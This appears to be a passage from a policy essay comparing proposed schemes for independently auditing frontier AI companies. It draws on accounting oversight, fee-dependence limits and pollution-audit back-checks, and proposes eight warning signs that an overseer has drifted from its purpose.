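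Except in such an emergency, the company would not have to carry out the recommendations. It could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, denying the verifier access or misleading the government, but not for rejecting the verifier's advice.

The verifier would apply a very loose standard, under which safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking probability and size into account. There is no agreed way to estimate the benefits or the risk. The EU's platform auditors also faced vague duties, and mostly checked procedures instead. The bill would remove one likely reason for the auditors' caution by protecting verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Victims therefore couldn't sue a verifier that had merely been careless, and the main penalty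 for bad work would be losing the license.

### When a verifier should lose its license

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. It could keep the license by showing that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate repair that the company did not make.

A game-theory model supports this rule. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han studied a market in which AI companies buy oversight from private regulators. They found that rewarding regulators only for catching unsafe behavior is a mistake. Companies adjust their conduct to how hard regulators look, so a regulator that deters misconduct has nothing to catch, earns no reward, and stops investing in better tests. They recommend paying regulators unless they miss something they should have found.

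The exception works only if missed faults are discovered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful testing costs a verifier an extra $2 million and cuts its chance of missing a serious fault from 30% to 10%. Losing the license would cost it $20 million. If every missed fault is eventually discovered, careful testing saves the verifier an expected $4 million (0.2 × $20 million), which is more than the testing costs. If only one in four is discovered, the expected saving falls to $1 million, and the verifier makes more money by testing less carefully.

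The bill would let an under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department, who would issue the licenses, order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings. This could catch faults the verifier missed. It would be close to a Gujarat back-check if the under secretary assigned it to a different verifier without warning. But the bill sets no minimum number of repeat assessments, so officials could neglect them, as Gujarat's did.

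### What Anthropic has proposed

In June 2026 Anthropic published its own plan for federal rules. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that each frontier developer should have at least one qualified independent evaluator publish a review of its tests and risk reports. The reviews would therefore cover the company's reasoning about risk as well as its compliance with its own rules. Quartz (2026) reports that the plan would also let the government block or delay the release of a model that posed a catastrophic risk.

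The Decoder reports that Anthropic proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, so that a developer could not pick the most lenient one. Developers would have to hire evaluators who have no financial ties to them. A fee is a financial tie, so the rule needs either an exception for fees or another source of money. Anthropic suggested that governments and industry ensure that evaluators have funding, which could mean a common pool.

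A later draft seems to have been weaker. It was a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and Politico published it in October. According to The Next Web, the bill would not require evaluators to have a license, and it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates objected that the main bill already before Congress was stronger. Anthropic promised to rewrite a provision that would have overridden some state laws.

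In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined another set of rules in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Permanent inspectors, like those the NRC stations at nuclear plants, see a company's daily practice rather than what it prepares for a visit, but they may grow friendly with the staff after working beside them for years.

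### The schemes compared

The last row of the table describes the design in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which is a research proposal, not a bill. The FRONTIER Act row covers only the Act's licensed verifiers.

| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who checks the auditor? | What is public? | What follows a bad finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The company | The company | Silent | Summary and redacted report | No automatic penalty; the attorney general can sue |
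| White House accord | The company | Not announced; presumably the company | Nobody announced | Nothing announced | Board committee is to see that the company fixes the problem |
| FRONTIER Act | The company, from licensed verifiers | Not specified; presumably the company | Commerce Department, which can revoke licenses | Summary and redacted report | The company must respond; suspension if the risk is imminent |
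| Anthropic's June plan | An assignment system | Unclear | A rating system | The evaluator's review | Government could block or delay release |
| Brundage and colleagues | Not fixed; standard contract terms to prevent shopping | Alternatives to payment by the company, still to be explored | An independent oversight body | Summary or redacted report | No fixed penalty; government buyers could require audits |

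The schemes are most alike in what gets published and differ most in who checks the auditor. Publication is the easier reform because companies can protect themselves with redactions. The FRONTIER Act lets officials read the full report and review any redaction they think goes too far. An outsider who sees only the public version of an Illinois report will find it hard to tell whether the company redacted something out of caution or because it was convenient.

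### Auditing a whole company

Brundage, who works at the auditing research group AVERI, and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as a process in which outsiders use confidential information to rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims. Auditors would also judge the company's practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Including industry best practice would stop a company from passing merely because it had promised very little.

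The proposed audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the AI, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. An auditor would look at the company's software, its hardware and how it makes decisions. Testing a single model can miss most of this. A model may refuse every dangerous request in a test while a copy without safeguards runs inside the company, or while an intruder steals the model's file. The Hugging Face attack began in a test inside OpenAI, so an audit limited to released products would have missed the conditions that led to it.

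Because audits differ in how much they can establish, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Can auditors do it now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Yes; it is the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential access and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
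| AAL-3 | Conclusions that take still fewer of the company's claims for granted | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet |

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol looks like AAL-1, because it relied partly on OpenAI's own test scores and questionnaire answers. At AAL-2, an auditor might compare such answers with internal records and interviews. A determined company could still keep a second set of records or hide a training run, and only AAL-4 would rule that out. Brundage and colleagues call for research and early trials to make the two highest levels possible.

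The levels are useful even if nobody reaches the top two. A company that announces an "independent audit" could mean anything from a week of testing to a year of access, and customers would know which if the company stated the level. The Illinois auditor's right to see internal materials would fit AAL-2 better than AAL-1, although under the law the auditor mainly checks whether the company kept its promises.

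### Keeping the auditor independent

Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships with AI companies. People would have to wait before moving between the industry and auditing, in either direction. Contracts would follow standard terms, so a company could not seek out an auditor that accepted less access or a less demanding scope. Auditors would choose their own measures and criteria, and companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

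The evidence for these measures is uneven. The strongest evidence on independence comes from Gujarat, but it concerns the more radical reform of assigning and paying auditors centrally. Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. Brundage and colleagues seem to recognize this, since they want "alternative payment models" explored urgently.

One alternative is to pay for audits with a levy on developers. The Illinois bill already makes large developers share the cost of administering the law, and the FRONTIER Act would charge them fees for a similar purpose. Either could also require them to pay into a common fund for auditors' fees, with an official or a lottery assigning the auditor. This would be the closest to what worked in Gujarat, and it would be simple to run with so few companies.

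Insurers are another possible source of money. An insurer wants to know how likely the accidents it covers are. Brundage and colleagues ask governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies. But insurance covers losses only up to a limit. An insurer liable for at most $1 billion loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has too little reason to care about the largest disasters.

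Brundage and colleagues have a stake in whether audits become compulsory. They include staff of METR, Apollo Research and a company that insures AI, all of which could gain business if that happened. It counts in their favor that they also propose controls on auditors, which would make it harder for auditors to do poor work.

### The accounting board

Brundage and colleagues model their oversight of auditors on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, an American nonprofit corporation. Congress created it in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose fraudulent accounts the firm Arthur Andersen had approved. Until then, accountants had mostly reviewed one another's work, as they still do for SOC 2 reports.

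Firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board writes auditing standards, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve, and can fine firms or bar them from this work. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a levy. Companies still pay their own auditors, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a committee of independent directors to choose the auditor and bans auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

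The board's inspectors examine the working papers from a sample of audits. They found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. A serious deficiency means that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, though the accounts may still have been correct. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors choose many audits that look risky. Even so, these figures are high for an industry with a century of practice and settled standards, both of which AI auditing lacks.

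Some evidence suggests that inspections improve audits. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign companies listed in the United States, some of which had auditors in countries that barred the board's inspectors. Auditors whom the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than a randomized experiment would provide, but it agrees with the results in Gujarat.

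The board's inspections have been compromised at least once. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG partners obtained confidential lists of the audits it planned to inspect, with help from current and former board employees, and went back over the files before the inspectors arrived. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019 for this and for cheating on training exams. A back-check loses most of its value if the auditor knows in advance which work will be checked. Such leaks may be more likely in AI, where checkers and the people they check come from an even smaller group.

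The board also has little protection from politicians. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that had made its members hard to remove, and the SEC can now dismiss them at will. The SEC replaced the whole board after the change of administration in 2017, and removed its chair in 2021. In 2025 another chair resigned at the request of the SEC's new head. That year the House voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision because it broke the rules for budget bills.

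An AI board with the same structure would have the same weakness. The FRONTIER Act would go further by having the Commerce Secretary appoint the official who licenses verifiers. The Commerce Department also oversees the government's AI testing center, whose public reports officials halted in 2026.

### Are there enough auditors?

Strict independence rules could leave too few auditors, because a waiting period would keep out former company staff just as demand for audits rises. Brundage and colleagues answer that several organizations can form a consortium or subcontract the parts they can't do, and that accreditation could have different grades and specialties. Nobody has tried these arrangements for audits of whole AI companies.

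The number of people needed may be manageable. If each of the accord's six signatories needed 15 technical specialists, the total would be 90, slightly fewer than the technical staff of the British institute. Requiring a second team to repeat part of the work would raise the total, as would more frequent audits. A Massachusetts bill would require independent evaluations every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

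In Gujarat, the same audit firms became more honest when their incentives changed, which is a reason to worry less about auditors' backgrounds than about their fees. Central payment would not stop an auditor from hoping for a job at the audited company, but a waiting period before the auditor could work there would address that. A long waiting period before former AI company employees could become auditors would sacrifice more expertise, and barring them from auditing their own former employer might achieve most of the benefit.

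Others would give the government the main role in auditing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed framework that relies on private assessors. It argues that the assessors would have to start from scratch, and that with roughly five frontier companies, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes that the government examine each developer from the start, with accredited private verifiers perhaps added later.

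A government examiner does not need to please a company to keep it as a client, but the examiner's superiors may want a favorable result, or no published result at all. Brundage and colleagues also warn against relying entirely on governments for expertise and speed. The American testing center's small budget and unstable leadership support this warning, though the British institute's record suggests that a government body can attract capable staff if ministers pay for them.

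### Audits that go out of date

AI companies can release several models between yearly audits. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 and its first GPT-6 models in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra was available by the start of December. An auditor who finished in May would have examined none of these models. Written standards also become outdated, and a company that has built its procedures around the standards has a reason to resist changing them.

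Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding list the assumptions it depends on and expire automatically when one of them stops being true. Auditors would examine areas that change slowly, such as management, at set intervals, carry out extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and monitor fast-changing systems automatically. Under the FRONTIER Act's version of this, a verifier would have seven days to send a new report after deciding that an earlier approval no longer held, and could lose its license if technology made its methods obsolete.

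There is good evidence of the problem, including the NRC's equipment labels and the EU platform audits, but hardly any that this remedy works. Automatic expiry depends on somebody noticing that an assumption has failed. The company will usually know first, and it would have to be willing to say so. A fixed expiry date is cruder but doesn't rely on the company to report the failure, so a sensible rule would include both.

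### Who checks the overseer?

An oversight body can displace its goal as easily as an auditor can, even if nobody abandons the stated purpose. The accounting board, for example, publishes deficiency rates. An overseer that wanted to look strict could raise its rate by recording trivial paperwork faults, and one that wanted to show that its industry had improved could lower its rate by inspecting easier audits.

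Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent studies of the quality of audits and publish the results. These studies would give outsiders a second opinion on both the auditors and their overseer, though AI companies are a doubtful source of funding. Brundage and colleagues also want government to approve the overseer's standards, which would give the standards legitimacy but would not prevent lenient standards if the government itself wanted them.

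The FRONTIER Act would require GAO, Congress's audit office, to report every year on whether there are enough verifiers and how independent they are from the AI industry. The bill does not require GAO to repeat a sample of their tests, so GAO could find a verifier fully independent without learning whether that verifier overlooks dangerous models.

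## Warning signs that outsiders can check

Outsiders can check eight signs that an overseer of AI may have drifted from its purpose, from dependence on one funder to a quiet change in who gives its leaders orders. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, so one alone is weak evidence of goal displacement. Accountants and governments have set numerical limits for one of the eight, an auditor's dependence on a single client's fees, but had little evidence for the numbers they chose.

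### The eight signs

| Sign | What to measure | Where the data would come from | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on one source | Largest funder's or client's share of income; largest developer's share of pre-release tests | Accounts, tax filings, lists of funders, developers' system cards | Few funders or developers exist |
| Results just inside a limit | Number just inside compared with number just outside | Published audits and test reports | Companies aim to meet the limit exactly |
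| A repeat check disagrees | Gap between two checks of the same thing | Back-checks, public audit offices, second evaluators | Something changed in between, or the checks asked different questions |
| Fewer published results | Share of major model releases with a public result | The overseer's website, system cards | Details could help attackers |
| Activity reported in place of changes | Repairs, delays and adopted recommendations | Annual reports, companies' replies | Confidentiality hides the changes |
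| Few adverse findings | Share of opinions that are unfavorable | Published reports | The companies are complying |
| Staff movement | Share of departing staff who join a company they checked | Staff pages, professional profiles | Few other employers need their skills |
| Reporting line moved without a public decision | Who gives instructions, compared with the last official order | Organization charts, letters, press reports | Officials wanted faster coordination |

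An outsider can check whether results cluster just inside a limit by counting those in two narrow bands of equal width, one on each side. If true values vary smoothly and nobody adjusts the results, the counts should be roughly equal. Suppose 40 published impact ratios from New York's hiring audits lie within 0.02 of the 0.80 threshold, and 32 of them are on the favorable side. A split at least that favorable would occur by chance about once in 11,000 times. But employers might have tuned their software to reach 0.80, which would produce the same pattern without any misreporting. In Gujarat, the back-checks ruled out that kind of explanation for the pollution readings. The test also needs many comparable results, and METR has published too few.

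The number of reports can fall just because companies released fewer models, so the share of major releases with a public result is a better measure. For the American testing center, an outsider should also count American and Chinese models separately, because the center's pause in publishing may not cover both.

The changes companies make, like those the National Transportation Safety Board tracks, are the most direct evidence that an overseer still serves its purpose. An AI evaluator that has promised confidentiality could still publish how many flaws it reported and how many the developer fixed.

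A low rate of adverse findings may only reflect who chose to publish, as the two collections of New York audits suggest. Staff movement is even harder to interpret. It would be more worrying if staff who later joined a company had judged it more leniently than their colleagues did, but outsiders could check this only if reports named who made each judgment.

A new reporting line sometimes shows up in ordinary correspondence. Senator Budd sent his letter about the American center to its two White House co-managers more than three months before the press reported their role.

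### Limits on fee dependence

Under the accounting profession's international ethics code, clients may pay their auditors, but the payment always counts as a threat to independence. *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021), from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), which writes the code, limits the share of a firm's total fees that may come from one client. The European Union has its own limit in a 2014 regulation, and Britain has stricter ones, explained in *Fee dependency limits*, a helpsheet from the British accountants' body ICAEW. All three sets of rules are strictest for "public interest entities", which include companies listed on a stock exchange.

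| Rules | Public interest entities | Other clients |
|---|---|---|
| International code | Over 15% for two years: consider an outside review before giving the opinion. After five years: resign | Over 30% for five years: consider an outside review |
| EU regulation | Over 15% in each of three years: tell the client's audit committee. At most two more years | Not covered |
| British standard of 2019 | Regularly over 5%: disclose, and consider safeguards. Regularly over 10%: decline or leave | Regularly over 10%: disclose, and get an outside review. Regularly over 15%: decline or leave |

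The international code's numerical limits are less strict than they appear. The firm itself decides whether an outside review would be a useful safeguard, so a dependent auditor judges how serious its own dependence is. After five years the firm "shall cease to be the auditor", unless a regulator or professional body agrees that staying would serve the public interest. IESBA (2024) lists this rule among the code's prohibitions despite this exception. In the EU, the client's audit committee decides whether the auditor may stay for an extra period, which "shall not, in any case, exceed two years".

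Britain revised its ethical standard for auditors in 2024. According to ICAEW's *Elevating ethical standards*, the new version keeps the 10% and 15% fee limits for unlisted clients and counts clients with the same owner together. *Key changes to the revised Ethical Standard*, from the FRC, the British audit regulator, reports that small firms fear a downward spiral. If a firm drops a client that provides 16% of its fees, a second client that provided 13% now provides 13/84, or 15.5%, and the firm may have to drop that one too.

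A separate EU rule caps the fees an auditor can earn from selling other services to a company it audits. After three years, these fees may not exceed 70% of the average audit fee. PANA's *Limit on audit firm fees according to EU Regulation No. 537/2014* (2026), a guide from Poland's audit regulator, describes this cap as working alongside a ban on some services. The banned services include designing a client's financial controls. The AI equivalent would be to ban auditors from writing the safety frameworks they later check.

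IESBA had little evidence for its thresholds. In its 2020 *Proposed Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code*, the board said it knew of no reason to revisit the 15% limit and had "no empirical evidence" for where to set the 30% one. It conceded that the thresholds were "not scientifically determined" and promised to consider reviewing them later. It chose a five-year period partly because the EU already used one.

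Evidence that the fee limits work is also thin. The European Commission's *Study on the Audit Directive* (2022) found that the EU's audit reforms had made auditors more independent but had not changed competition as intended. The reforms also made companies change auditors periodically and banned some services, so the fee limits may not be the reason auditors became more independent. *European market reaction to audit reforms* estimates from share prices that investors added about €109 billion to companies' value when the EU proposed the changes, partly because of a cap on the auditor's total fees. Investors evidently expected the cap to help, but that doesn't show that it did.

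The accounting limits would work badly for frontier AI. A specialist auditor whose only clients were the six signatories of the White House accord, all paying equal fees, would get 16.7% of its income from each, above the 15% limit. A large accounting firm would stay far below the limit whether or not it understood AI. Copying the limit unchanged would favor the kind of firm that mostly checked documents when it audited Europe's online platforms. Britain's rules give new audit firms up to two years' leeway with unlisted clients if another firm reviews the work, but a young AI auditor would probably need longer.

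Fee limits would also miss METR's dependence, which is on access rather than fees. They would work better in the SOC 2 market, where software vendors supply small accounting firms with customers. The international code tells auditors to consider the importance of "a third party referring the client" as well as the client itself, and that description fits these vendors.

### Which indicators predict a poor audit

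Accounting researchers can test warning signs because they have records of audits that went wrong. *Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, 2021) uses 141 American enforcement cases and 153 shareholder lawsuits that alleged specific faults in an audit. The most common allegation was that the auditor had gathered too little evidence, and lack of independence was fifth. The study compares these companies with others whose managers, but not auditors, had faced similar cases, and tests whether 14 popular indicators predicted the six most common allegations.

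When the researchers tested every indicator together, only restatements (corrections to accounts a company has already published) consistently predicted all six. Two other indicators predicted five. Auditors faced fewer allegations if auditing made up a larger share of what the client paid them, or if they specialized locally in the client's industry. The auditors nearly always settled, so for most of the allegations, no court decided whether they were true.

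The result on fees supports limiting an auditor's other services more than limiting its dependence on one client. Rajgopal and colleagues also tested how important the client was to the auditor, but do not list it among the good predictors. Other research is divided. *Auditor fees and audit quality* found that higher total fees went with lower audit quality, which is consistent with auditors protecting their income. But *Audit Fee Research on Issues Related to Ethics* (Hay, 2017), a review commissioned by IESBA, found no sign of widespread ethical problems from fees. Most of the studies Hay reviewed did not find that selling other services made audits worse, although a few did.

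Aobdia, in *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?*, compared 15 academic indicators of audit quality with confidential records of inspections by the American accounting oversight board and by the audit firms themselves. Three indicators were associated with the faults found in both kinds of inspection: restatements, audit fees, and whether a company's profit was zero or just above it. Seven were associated with the faults found in only one kind, and five with neither. In an earlier version of the study, Aobdia reported that the publicly available indicators, even taken together, predicted the board's findings poorly.

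A profit just above zero is an example of a result just inside a limit, because managers dislike reporting a loss. Rajgopal and colleagues expected auditors of companies with small profits to face more allegations, but found that they faced fewer. This may be because the comparison group consisted of companies already in trouble. Without a repeat measurement, a result just inside a limit is therefore an unreliable warning sign, even in accounting.

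Adverse findings don't prove good auditing either. The earlier version of Aobdia's paper found more faults in audits where the auditor had warned that the client might fail. An auditor may issue such a warning to protect itself and still do poor work. Lamoreaux's evidence for the oversight board's inspections relied partly on these warnings, so it is slightly weaker.

Different measures of failure can also give conflicting results. Although the oversight board reports high deficiency rates, *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) found that material errors in published accounts had been fairly rare since 2007, judged against a common benchmark of 5%. An article from NACD, an association of company directors, cites a count by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, of 4,668 inspected audits from 2009 to 2022. Inspectors found 31% of them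 deficient, but only 37 of all the inspected audits, less than 1%, led to a major restatement.

Both measures can be accurate, since an audit can be deficient even when the accounts are correct. Restatements also miss errors that nobody discovers. An AI evaluator could likewise test a harmless model carelessly and keep a clean record. The closest AI equivalent to a restatement would be an evaluator's public correction, or the discovery after release of a danger that the evaluator had ruled out. Outsiders could keep a dated list of both, though they would learn little from it about an evaluator whose conclusions nobody rechecks.

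### How much one sign proves

Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 of 1,000 overseers have drifted from their purpose, and that a warning sign appears in 80% of those that have drifted and 30% of those that have not. The sign then appears in 160 overseers that have drifted and 240 that have not, so an overseer with the sign has a 40% chance (160 of 400) of having drifted. That is double the 20% rate among all overseers, but an overseer with the sign is still more likely not to have drifted.

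A second sign with the same rates, independent of the first, would appear in 128 of the 160 drifted overseers that show the first sign and in 72 of the 240 that show it but have not drifted. The probability of drift rises to 128/200, or 64%, for overseers with both signs. The absence of a sign is also informative, since only 40 of the 600 overseers without the first sign, or about 7%, have drifted.

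In practice, the signs are seldom independent, because one cause can produce several of them. A budget cut could leave an institute with fewer published results, fewer adverse findings and staff who leave for AI companies, even if everyone who remains still cares about its purpose. Suppose that, because of such shared causes, the second sign appears in 70% of the sound overseers that have the first sign and 90% of the drifted ones that have it. The second sign would then raise the probability that an overseer has drifted only from 40% to 46% (144/312).

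A critic who looks for warning signs will usually find some, even in a sound overseer. If eight independent signs each appear in 30% of sound overseers, about 94% of sound overseers will show at least one sign and about 74% will show at least two. The 64% figure applies only if the critic chose the two signs before looking. A fair assessor would choose which signs to check in advance and also report the ones that were absent.

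One sign that rarely has an innocent explanation is stronger evidence of drift than two that often do. If a sign appeared in 80% of overseers that had drifted but only 5% of the others, seeing it alone would raise the probability of drift from 20% to 80%. A well-designed repeat check may come closest to providing such a sign, since an honest auditor's results are unlikely to differ greatly from those of a second team that measures the same thing soon afterward.

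### When a sign becomes a target

Overseers that know which signs outsiders watch can improve those signs without improving their work. An evaluator could split one report into three to appear more productive. An auditor could appear less dependent on a large client by dividing that client's fees among several related companies, though Britain's rule on clients with the same owner makes this harder.

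In *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, Aobdia and Petacchi found that large audit firms' inspections of their own work were often predictable, and that audit teams concentrated their effort on the audits that inspectors went on to choose. The extra work improved the teams' chance of a good rating, and after receiving one they reduced their effort again. There was still some evidence of better accounts in the year of the inspection. A predictable check on AI auditors might also improve the work it covers, but the results would make the rest of their work look better than it was.

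### The cases compared

The main cases differ in where the pressure came from, and several do not show goal displacement at all.

| Case | Main source of pressure | What displaced the goal | Signs that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blau's employment agency | Managers who counted interviews | The number of interviews | Activity in place of results |
| American AI testing center | White House officials | Displacement not shown | Fewer published results; reporting line moved |
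| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers; the US government, through AI companies | Displacement not shown | Reliance on a few companies for access |
| Atomic Energy Commission | Congress and utilities | Reactor building, which was also its legal duty | Withheld test results |
| Minerals Management Service | The government's need for oil revenue | Revenue, which was also its legal duty | None of the eight clearly |
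| Nuclear Regulatory Commission before 1979 | Licensing work and inherited procedures | Completed licenses and equipment labels | Activity in place of changes |
| METR | Developers that grant access | Displacement not shown | Reliance on a few developers; staff movement |
| New York's enforcement agency | Too few staff and a weak law | Possibly the handling of complaints | Few adverse findings; repeat check disagreed |
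| EU platform auditors | Clients and fear of liability | Document checks, though fear of liability explains them better | Few adverse findings on systemic risk |
| SOC 2 auditors linked to Delve | Clients in a hurry and the vendor | Fraud rather than displacement, if the allegations are true | Possible reliance on one vendor |
| Gujarat's pollution auditors | Plants that chose and paid them | Keeping clients, through knowingly false reports | Results just inside limits; repeat check disagreed; few adverse findings |

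The table cannot show how well the signs work, because the signs came from the same cases. A proper test would apply them to other overseers and then determine independently which had drifted. The cases suggest that false alarms happen, since METR and the British institute both show the first sign without evidence of displacement.

Government institutes are most exposed to pressure from politicians, who control their budgets, leadership and permission to publish. The first things to check are therefore who an institute reports to and what share of its tests lead to a public result.

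Independent evaluators are most vulnerable to pressure from whoever grants them access to the model. An outsider can compare the terms of successive evaluations by the same evaluator, including how many days it had, which versions of the model it could use and what the developer could remove from the report. METR already publishes many of these terms. Worse terms after a critical report would be suspicious, although a developer in a hurry to launch might shorten every outsider's test.

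Auditors are most exposed to pressure from their clients. Their fees and changes of client are worth tracking, but these figures are often unavailable to the public, even though the audited company usually has them. Repeating a sample of the auditor's work, as was done in Gujarat, is a more direct check.
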